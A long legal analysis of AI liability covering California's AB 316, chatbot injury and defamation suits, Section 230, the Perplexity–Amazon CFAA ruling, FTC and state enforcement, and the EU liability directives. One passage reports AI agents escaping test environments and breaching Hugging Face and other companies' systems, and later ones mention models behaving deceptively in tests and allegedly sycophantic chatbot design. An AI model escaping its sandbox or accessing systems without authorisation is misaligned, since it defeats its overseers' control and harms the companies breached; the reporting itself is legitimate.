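California has barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, including that the system did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

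The law probably changes few outcomes, because courts had shown little sympathy for the autonomy defense, but it may spare plaintiffs from arguing about it. The harder problem is that companies can still make much of the same argument by disputing foreseeability. A company cannot claim that its chatbot acted alone, but it can present evidence that no careful developer would have predicted the answer. Calo anticipated this when he wrote about robots that behave in unexpected ways. A court could respond by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as Conway did, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the exact words.

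Foreseeability is central to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI also invoked the First Amendment, but the widow says the amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

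Apart from the free speech argument, OpenAI's defense has little to do with AI. A bookstore or shooting range sued over a customer's crime would make the same defense, and American courts are reluctant to hold businesses responsible for such crimes. The widow can cite the same Florida rule on foreseeable risk that helped Garcia. OpenAI can reply that a danger to the app's own user is easier to foresee than a danger to strangers. The technology may matter most for the evidence it provides. Unlike a bookseller, who doesn't know what a customer does with a book, a chatbot company may have a record of the entire conversation, so the court will have to consider what OpenAI knew or should have noticed.

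The table sorts the main arguments by how much they depend on AI being new.

| Argument | Where it arose | Does it depend on AI being new? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is responsible for itself | *Moffatt*, in the tribunal's paraphrase | Yes | Rejected, and now barred in California |
| A chatbot is a service, not a product | *Garcia*, California cases | Partly, since social media companies use it too | Rejected in *Garcia* for defects in the app |
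| Chatbot output is protected speech | *Garcia*, Florida State case | Partly, since game makers use it too | Left open in *Garcia* |
| The reader did not believe the statement | *Walters* | No | Accepted |
| The user misused the product | *Raine* | No | Not decided in the February 2026 order |
| The company could not foresee the crime | Florida State case | No | Disputed by the widow |

OpenAI's lawyers won *Walters* by relying on traditional defamation principles, as Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT’s alleged false output* describes, and their defense did not depend on novelty. Causation may be an equally valuable defense in the suicide cases. A jury will have to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death that may also have had other causes, a problem plaintiffs have faced in suits against schools, doctors and jails.

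### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

If Section 230 applied, it could protect AI companies far more than any of these defenses. Its immunity covers only information that someone else provided, so the dispute is over who provides a chatbot's answer.

Suppose a blog falsely calls a restaurant owner a thief, and a user asks a chatbot about the restaurant. If the chatbot quotes the blog and links to it, the chatbot's company has a good claim to immunity under *Zeran* because the blogger provided the accusation. If the chatbot accurately paraphrases the blog, immunity is less certain. The company can cite the part of Section 230 that covers software that analyzes or digests content, but the owner can reply that the company's model wrote the sentence.

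When a chatbot invents an accusation, as ChatGPT did about Walters, the company behind it has a weak argument for immunity. The company might attribute the information to the millions of people whose writing trained the model, or to the user who typed the question, but none of them made the accusation. Roommates.com lost its immunity for helping to develop allegedly unlawful content, and a company whose model adds a false accusation seems to do much the same. The company could more plausibly blame a user who asked for lies about a neighbor and then published them.

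During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so falls outside Section 230's immunity. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Neither view binds a court, because Gorsuch's remark was tentative and came in a case about recommendations, and legislators' statements decades after a statute passed don't change it.

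The Georgia and Florida judges decided *Walters* and *Garcia* on other grounds, so neither case is a precedent on Section 230. In May 2026 the National Law Review still wrote that AI companies "may" argue that they have this immunity. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta*, a social media case, that a company that loses a Section 230 motion can't appeal immediately (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The case did not involve generated text, but the ruling reduces what an AI company in the western states could gain from raising the immunity early.

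The immunity is also hard to reconcile with the free speech defense, because a company that calls an answer its own expression can hardly claim that somebody else provided it. Character Technologies avoided this contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive the output. And many of the claims in *Garcia* and the OpenAI cases concern age checks and other features, so the plaintiffs could argue, as the parents did in *Lemmon v. Snap*, that they are suing over design.

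In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction under German law that prohibits Google from repeating claims made in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The model had apparently conflated them with other companies, and none of the linked sources made the connection. According to Glyn Moody's account on Techdirt, the court treated the overview as Google's own content and Google as directly responsible.

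The court used a familiar distinction between one's own statements and other people's, although Moody presents the case as another example of law lagging behind technology. The result was new for Google because the court treated the statements as Google's own, whereas a list of search results mostly points to what others have written. The injunction is provisional and did not award the publishers damages. Its reasoning would still be useful to an American plaintiff, because immunity under Section 230 also depends on whose content it is.

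### Whose access is it?

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so a court may have to decide who took an action as well as who wrote a text. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can enter a user's Amazon account and buy what the user asks for. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site. When Perplexity did not comply, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law.

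In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop its Assistant from entering users' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive, even if users had given the Assistant permission. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

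At the hearing, one appeals judge said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent, according to a news report on Stockopedia. In their August 4 opinion, the judges acknowledged that there is almost no case law on responsibility for AI agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue one of first impression, meaning that no court had decided it before.

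The court nonetheless resolved the appeal by reading the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. That word refers to a person or an organization, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to identify who was using it. Perplexity's own servers did not contact Amazon's, because the Assistant worked through the browser on the user's computer. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's site and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win against Perplexity, so the court lifted the order.

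Perplexity benefited because the court treated its agent as an instrument and held that a human being was using it, not because the technology fell outside the law. Rivers had similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of a website. The two rulings make different parties responsible because Air Canada ran its own chatbot, whereas Perplexity gave its tool to customers. That leaves the customers exposed to liability, and the court noted that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control how they enter the site.

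The judges also feared that Amazon's theory could make criminals of customers who merely used an agent to shop, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The hacking law carries criminal penalties, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly so that people know what is illegal. Novelty helped the defendant in that limited sense, but it will help less in a negligence case, where courts do not resolve every doubt in the defendant's favor.

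The court also limited its ruling to the hacking laws and the facts before it. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. A software trade association that supported Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Goldman similarly commented on McCarthy's article that a company that gives its users' agents enough help becomes the one accessing the site, but nobody knows how much help is enough. An agent that runs on its developer's servers might be past that point. On September 10, the court declined to rehear the case, according to Everything-PR, and the dispute returned to the district judge.

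The ruling came shortly after two incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems without any user asking them to. During a test, an OpenAI system broke out of its isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had breached three companies. Anthropic had told some of the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems.

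Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, reports that commentators generally think prosecutors would struggle to apply the hacking law, because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He contrasts the incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that disabled much of the early internet. Its author was convicted under the same law, but he had written and released the worm himself.

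These incidents come closer to a legal gap than the chatbot cases do. A crime that requires a person's intent may not cover a break-in that no person intended. As with the traffic code and the delivery robot, however, negligence law still applies when a statute has a gap. If an AI agent breached a company's systems, the company could sue the developer for testing the agent carelessly. It would have to prove what precautions the developer should have taken and what losses the intrusion caused. A configuration error would be much easier to explain to a jury than the model's reasoning.

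## Consumer protection enforcement in the United States, from online privacy to AI

A company can afford to sue when an AI agent breaches its systems, but most people misled by a website or chatbot lose too little money to justify hiring a lawyer, so they depend on consumer protection agencies. The main federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has applied the same statute to websites that collected personal data in the 1990s and to AI products in the 2020s. In both periods it sometimes chose to hold back, though it never treated either technology as outside the law.

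### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress added those words in 1938, without mentioning any technology. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie.

Proving unfairness requires more evidence. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

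A diary app that promises to keep entries private and then sells them to advertisers is plainly deceptive. If the app had promised nothing, the FTC would probably have to argue that the sale was unfair, which is harder because the user may not have lost any money. A company can therefore increase its risk of liability by publishing a privacy policy, much as Prodigy did by moderating its bulletin boards.

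The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of getting refunds for consumers, who can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. However, every state has its own consumer protection law, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation.

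### Self-regulation for the web

The FTC was policing online fraud by 1994, when it sued a man who had advertised an illegal credit repair program on America Online. It was slower to police online privacy because the White House wanted industry to try regulating itself first.

On July 1, 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which an interagency group under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner had prepared. It called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions. It also said governments should recognize the internet's "unique qualities", since rules written for telephones, radio and television might not fit. On privacy, the administration supported industry codes of conduct but said it would reconsider if they failed.

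The administration argued that new online privacy rules could wait, without disputing that fraud law applied online. This was a mild claim of legal novelty, and it came from a government rather than a defendant. The FTC set out to measure whether waiting worked.

In March 1998 the FTC's staff surveyed more than 1,400 websites. In the main sample of 674 commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about how they used it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Among 212 sites aimed at children, 89% collected personal information and 54% gave some kind of notice. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, which Congress passed that October, but gave industry more time where adults were concerned.

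That August the FTC announced its first internet privacy case. GeoCities hosted personal web pages for about two million members, and its registration form had optional questions about details such as income and marital status. According to the FTC, the company promised not to release those details without permission, then disclosed them to outside firms that used them for advertising. GeoCities denied the allegations and paid nothing, but it agreed to post a clear privacy notice and to get parents' consent before collecting information from young children.

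The case needed no new legal theory, because a broken promise in a web form is as deceptive as one in a mail-order catalog. But it did not address the 86% of sites in the 1998 sample that had promised nothing. The FTC told Congress that it generally lacked authority to make companies adopt privacy policies, so the gap in the law was at least partly real for sites that made no promises.

The FTC's 2000 survey covered 335 randomly chosen sites with at least 39,000 monthly visitors, plus 91 of the 100 busiest. It found that 88% of the random sample and all of the busiest sites disclosed something about privacy. Part of the increase since 1998 may be due to the choice of busier sites, but pressure on industry clearly had some effect. The FTC also checked the notices for four practices: telling people about data collection, giving them choices, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure.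 Only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the busiest sites at least partly followed all four.

In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law requiring commercial websites to follow these practices. Orson Swindle dissented because he thought self-regulation was working. Thomas Leary dissented in part, objecting among other things that the proposal covered only online businesses. His objection was at odds with technological exceptionalism, since a store that sells its customers' data raises much the same problem as a website that does.

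Timothy Muris, whom President Bush had appointed as FTC chair, withdrew the agency's support for general privacy legislation in October 2001, about seventeen months after the agency had requested a law. He thought it was too soon to write a workable one, and pointed to the financial privacy act of 1999, which had led companies to mail Americans large numbers of notices that few could understand. Congress passed no general online privacy law in the next two decades.

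Muris continued enforcement and promised to increase the resources devoted to privacy by 50%. In 2002 the FTC settled cases against Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly over how they protected customers' data. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why he dropped the request. The change of administration is a more likely reason, although his complaint about the financial notices was reasonable and would have applied under any president.

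### "No AI exemption"

The FTC's leaders took a firmer position at the start of the generative AI boom. On April 25, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. In it, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices".

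The best-known line is from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, who said in the accompanying CFPB press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and the CFPB had already advised in 2022 that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complex, opaque or new to explain.

The joint statement created no rights or duties, but the FTC had already used its authority against AI companies. As Chopra and colleagues noted, the agency had required firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

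In December 2023 the FTC acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the agency, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of their families and searched an 11-year-old girl. In less than a week, the system identified one person more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country.

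The FTC called Rite Aid's use of facial recognition unfair. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, used blurry photographs, trained employees badly and did not track false alarms. None of these allegations required an expert to explain how the software recognized a face. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended what it called a pilot program before the investigation began, but it agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

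More than eleven years passed between the program's start and the order. Secrecy probably accounts for much of that time. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it, and shoppers who didn't know the system had flagged them couldn't complain about it.

### The sweep and the Rytr reversal

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced actions against five companies, which it called Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that three of the cases concerned deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud. These companies had promised that AI would help customers earn money from online stores. A fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had not tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

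Rytr was a harder case because the FTC did not accuse it of lying about its product. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could draft customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the service invented specific details unrelated to the user's input and let subscribers generate unlimited reviews. Three Democratic commissioners concluded that its only likely use was to produce fake reviews. Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. The final order banned Rytr from selling a review generator for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy.

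Ferguson became chair in January 2025. President Trump removed the remaining Democrats that March, and by December only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador set the Rytr order aside.

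Most of their reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* has nothing to do with novelty. A company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive, and they identified three situations in which this rule applies:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material. Rytr's customers might have produced some, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr had.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's could also draft an honest review for the user to edit.
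- The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. The FTC had found that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

They also found no evidence of likely injury to consumers, so the unfairness claim failed too.

After their legal analysis, they added that the order burdened "the nascent AI industry" and quoted Ferguson's earlier warning that such cases risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". This argument adds little to that analysis. If Rytr had broken no law, the order was wrong regardless of the industry's age, and the newness of an industry is not a defense to a Section 5 violation.

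The commissioners were right that the complaint lacked evidence of a published fake review. Their comparison with pencils and typewriters is weaker, because Rytr could invent a customer's experience with a shampoo and a pencil can't. A better complaint might have survived. The commission's membership had changed since 2024, with no change in the facts about Rytr.

When it announced the reversal, the FTC said it would continue to pursue people who used AI to break the law or deceived consumers about what their AI could do. In August 2026 it finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

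| Company | FTC's allegation | Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities, 1998 | Broke promises about members' data | Must post a privacy notice | None |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition carelessly | Five-year ban on its use for surveillance | None |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Made untested claims for a "robot lawyer" | Must stop making unsupported claims | $193,000 |
| Rytr, 2024 | Sold a tool for faking reviews | 20-year ban, set aside after a year | None |
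| Cox Media Group and two others, 2026 | Deceived customers about an AI marketing service | Final orders | $930,000 in total |

The direct federal penalty for a first deception is usually too small to worry a large AI developer, though an investigation can still be expensive and its findings can help private plaintiffs.

### A change of direction in 2026

An executive order against state AI laws directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 affects states that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In July 2026 the FTC responded with a draft policy stating that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. The draft singles out Colorado's AI law and asserts that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict.

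The FTC also restated in the draft that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Khan had used that principle to bring AI companies under existing law, but Ferguson's FTC was using it partly to protect them from state law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow helped found, wants the FTC to withdraw the draft. EFF (2026) argues that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the FTC can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. The preemption objection is strong because Section 5 prohibits deception but sets no rules for what an AI model must answer, and a company could usually comply with both Section 5 and a state law by telling users what it had changed.

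Meanwhile, the FTC had begun investigating the largest developers in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It confirmed the investigation on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, as Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make top executives testify.

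OpenAI had received a similar demand in July 2023, concerning data security and false statements about real people. In September 2025 the FTC had also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. That order was for a study, like the website surveys of the 1990s. Studies can reveal practices hidden from outsiders, but they also let an agency postpone deciding whether those practices are illegal.

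Budget is a poor explanation for these changes in direction. The FTC had about 1,700 employees around 1980 and fewer than 1,400 in 2024, so it could not sue every company that exaggerated. But the staff had already finished the Rytr case, and canceling a finished order saves very little money. The Rytr votes closely followed the change of administration. A commissioner who was outvoted 3 to 2 in 2024 was in the 2-to-0 majority that canceled the order in 2025.

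That explanation doesn't work for 2026, when the same chair and the same president went from protecting a young industry to demanding its documents in less than ten months. They changed course because of a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. By October, Curi notes, Ferguson was echoing the view that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. Officials' belief in the industry's promise evidently made them more patient, but that didn't last after the incidents.

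### State attorneys general

State officials had warned AI companies for two years that existing laws applied to them. In April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, advised that the state's consumer protection law covered AI like any other product. Oregon, New Jersey and California issued similar guidance the following winter. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised an error rate below one in 100,000, which Texas alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about the tool's accuracy and risks.

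Attorneys general then turned to chatbots and children. In August 2025, 44 of them told the leading AI companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. That December, a similar group warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state law. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had begun an investigation that he later expanded to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The civil suit has ten counts and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). Private plaintiffs had been suing over deaths linked to ChatGPT since the previous summer.

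On October 14, the same day as the FTC's demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The president, also a Republican, wants to override state AI laws, but these attorneys general still sued an AI company under general consumer law.

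The states allege that OpenAI deceived the public by saying ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging some users to harm themselves or others. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it.

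Consumer protection law lets the states avoid several of the arguments that have slowed private plaintiffs. It generally covers services as well as products, so the states don't have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product. To prove deception, they must identify what OpenAI promised and show that it was misleading, but they don't have to show that a conversation caused a particular death. A vague assurance that a company cares about safety may not count as a factual claim, and OpenAI can point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The design theory is riskier for the states because a court would have to decide when a chatbot's friendliness becomes an unfair practice.

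The possible state penalties are much larger than the FTC's. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a judge counted 20,000 misled users as separate violations, the total would be $200 million in one small state. Counting each misleading advertisement instead might reduce it to almost nothing. Families would still have to bring their own suits for compensation.

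OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Having better safeguards than competitors may help OpenAI show that its design was reasonable, but it doesn't make a false safety claim true. OpenAI's appeal for industry-wide policies suggests that legislatures are a better place than courts to decide what a chatbot company owes its users, though the company did not claim in this statement that existing law fails to cover chatbots.

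The states relied on statutes that many legislatures had modeled on Section 5. Florida's requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal act. Both levels of government therefore had similar legal tools when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the first state suit against OpenAI came three and a half years later. Part of the delay may be because many of the harms alleged in the complaints took place in private conversations, which officials could read only after families found them or companies disclosed them.

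Some of the remedies states want go well beyond correcting what OpenAI tells consumers. In September Florida asked a judge to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models. A judge who finds that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety can easily order it to stop making those claims, and could probably require age checks. Halting work on a model that no consumer has used would be much harder to justify, because no false promise has yet led anyone to buy it.

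## The European Union's proposed AI liability law

From 2017 the European Parliament, and later the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, argued that people harmed by AI might be unable to get compensation under existing rules. They wanted to protect victims, whereas companies that say old law doesn't fit their technology usually hope to pay less. The Commission proposed a law to help victims in 2022, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

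### Electronic persons

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the Commission to draft legislation. Paragraph 59(f), as quoted in International Finance, suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The law already treats companies as persons in this sense. They can own property, and their victims sue them rather than their shareholders.

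Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) reports that more than 150 experts signed it and called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". UP Magazine, which counted 220 signatories, quotes their main legal objection, that a company has human beings who represent and direct it, whereas a robot would not. According to the Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, the practical consequence would be to move responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

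A robot has no money, so a victim who won a judgment against it would collect nothing. Parliament could have solved that by requiring insurance, but a law can make manufacturers buy insurance without making their robots legal persons. The experts' criticism of Parliament was a little unfair, because Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider legal personhood for robots as one of several options.

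An expert group that the Commission had set up in 2018 reported in November 2019 that national laws gave victims at least basic protection. It found that machines didn't need legal personality because an existing person or company could answer for the harm they caused. It also expected some victims to have trouble proving their claims. Parliament abandoned electronic personhood in 2020, and the Commission never proposed it.

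### What a victim would have to prove

Most national laws in Europe, like American negligence law, require a victim to prove fault, damage and causation. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (September 2022), the European Commission called such rules "not suited" to AI. One reason was AI's opacity, which also makes design defects hard to prove in the American chatbot cases. Another was that several firms may have contributed to the harm. If one company trained a model, another built it into a product and a third operated the product, each can blame the other two. The Commission expected victims to face high initial costs and longer lawsuits, and some not to sue at all.

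The European Commission also worried that a court might stretch an old rule to help a deserving victim, leaving businesses unsure what the next court would do. Some governments were planning their own AI liability laws, which would have widened the differences among the EU's 27 national systems.

The European Commission's case for the law was mostly a prediction. It was based on studies and consultations rather than on lawsuits that victims had lost, and the Commission acknowledged that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were "not yet widely available on the market".

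### A rejected job application

Suppose an engineer applies for a job that pays €12,000 a year more than her current one. The employer's screening software, made by an outside developer, rejects her before anyone reads her application. She suspects that it penalizes women who have taken time off to raise children. EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. But she also wants to sue the developer, and for that claim she would have needed the proposed directive.

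A woman rejected by recruitment software would begin by asking the developer for its records on the software's training data. If it refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. She would need facts that made her claim plausible, for example that the software had accepted less qualified men. The court would have to limit its order to necessary evidence and protect trade secrets. It could order disclosure only for systems that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, classes as high-risk. These include recruitment software, which EUbusiness uses as an example in its account of the proposal.

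The claimant would then have to prove fault. If she were suing the developer of a high-risk system, she would have to show that it had breached particular AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Records showing that the developer never checked its data for bias could help prove a breach. If the developer defied a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would presume a breach unless the developer disproved it.

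The developer could still argue that its software would have rejected her anyway. Normally she would have to show how better data would have changed her score, which may be impossible when the software performs millions of calculations to produce it. The proposal's main innovation was that the court would presume this link if the bad data was reasonably likely to have affected the result. A failure to file paperwork would not qualify, because it is very unlikely to change a score. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence, for example by retraining the software on balanced data and showing that it still rejected her.

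She would also have to prove that the rejection had cost her money, and the proposal would not have made that easier. If she would otherwise have been one of four equally strong finalists, a court that compensates people for lost chances, as French courts do, might award her a quarter of the extra pay. Over two years that comes to €6,000, which might not cover an expert's fee for examining the software.

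The proposal would have done less for many other people. If a recruiter had read the software's score and then rejected the applicant, she could not have used the presumption, because the Commission thought harm was easy to trace when a human had made the decision. That reasoning is hard to defend if the recruiter relied on a score that nobody could explain. People harmed by systems outside the high-risk class could not have obtained a disclosure order, and could have used the presumption only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

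### The survey of businesses

The Commission opened its case for the directive with a 2020 Ipsos survey, in which liability ranked among the top three barriers to using AI for European companies. Among those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% cited liability, making it their most important external obstacle.

That figure leaves out companies that already used AI or had no plans to, and "external" obstacles don't include internal ones such as a shortage of skilled staff. The survey measured what companies said was holding them back, not whether liability had stopped a project. A company's fear of liability also doesn't show which reform it wants, since the proposal would have made the rules more predictable but also helped more victims win.

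The Commission expected businesses to gain overall. It cited an estimate that the reform would increase the value of the EU's AI market by €500 million to €1.1 billion in 2025, because clearer rules would reduce legal costs and make it easier to sell across borders.

The European Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation that ended in January 2022. Consumer organizations, citizens and academics strongly supported easing the burden of proof and wanted strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate and asked for narrow measures that would not limit innovation, although smaller firms were fairly open to easing the burden of proof. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions because they were the mildest tool available, and put off the decision on strict liability until a later review.

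### Software becomes a product

The Commission proposed a second liability law alongside the first, and this one passed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and includes software in its definition of a product. In a March 2024 draft, the European Union (2024) wrote that this "should be clarified", which suggests that legislators were settling a doubt rather than extending the law to an ungoverned activity. American judges are still deciding app by app whether software is a product.

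Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if its manufacturer was careful. A manufacturer that still controls its software after selling it is responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. It can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

The directive also gives victims much of the help with evidence that the Commission wanted for AI, but applies it to all products. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that they are likely. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot that reversed without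 warning could probably rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions.

| | AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Product Liability Directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Who may have to pay | Anyone at fault, including a business that uses AI | Mainly manufacturers and importers |
| What the victim must show | Fault, with help on evidence and causation | A defect, with help on evidence and causation |
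| Losses covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
| Disclosure orders | High-risk AI systems | All products |

Novelty remains a possible defense, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. An AI company might make this argument about behavior that no known test would have revealed. Countries can exclude the defense under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

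The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Its original text said after December 9, while the 1985 directive covers only products that reach the market before December 9, so neither would have covered a product that first reached the market on that day. Legislators closed this gap with the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), which took its final form in May 2026.

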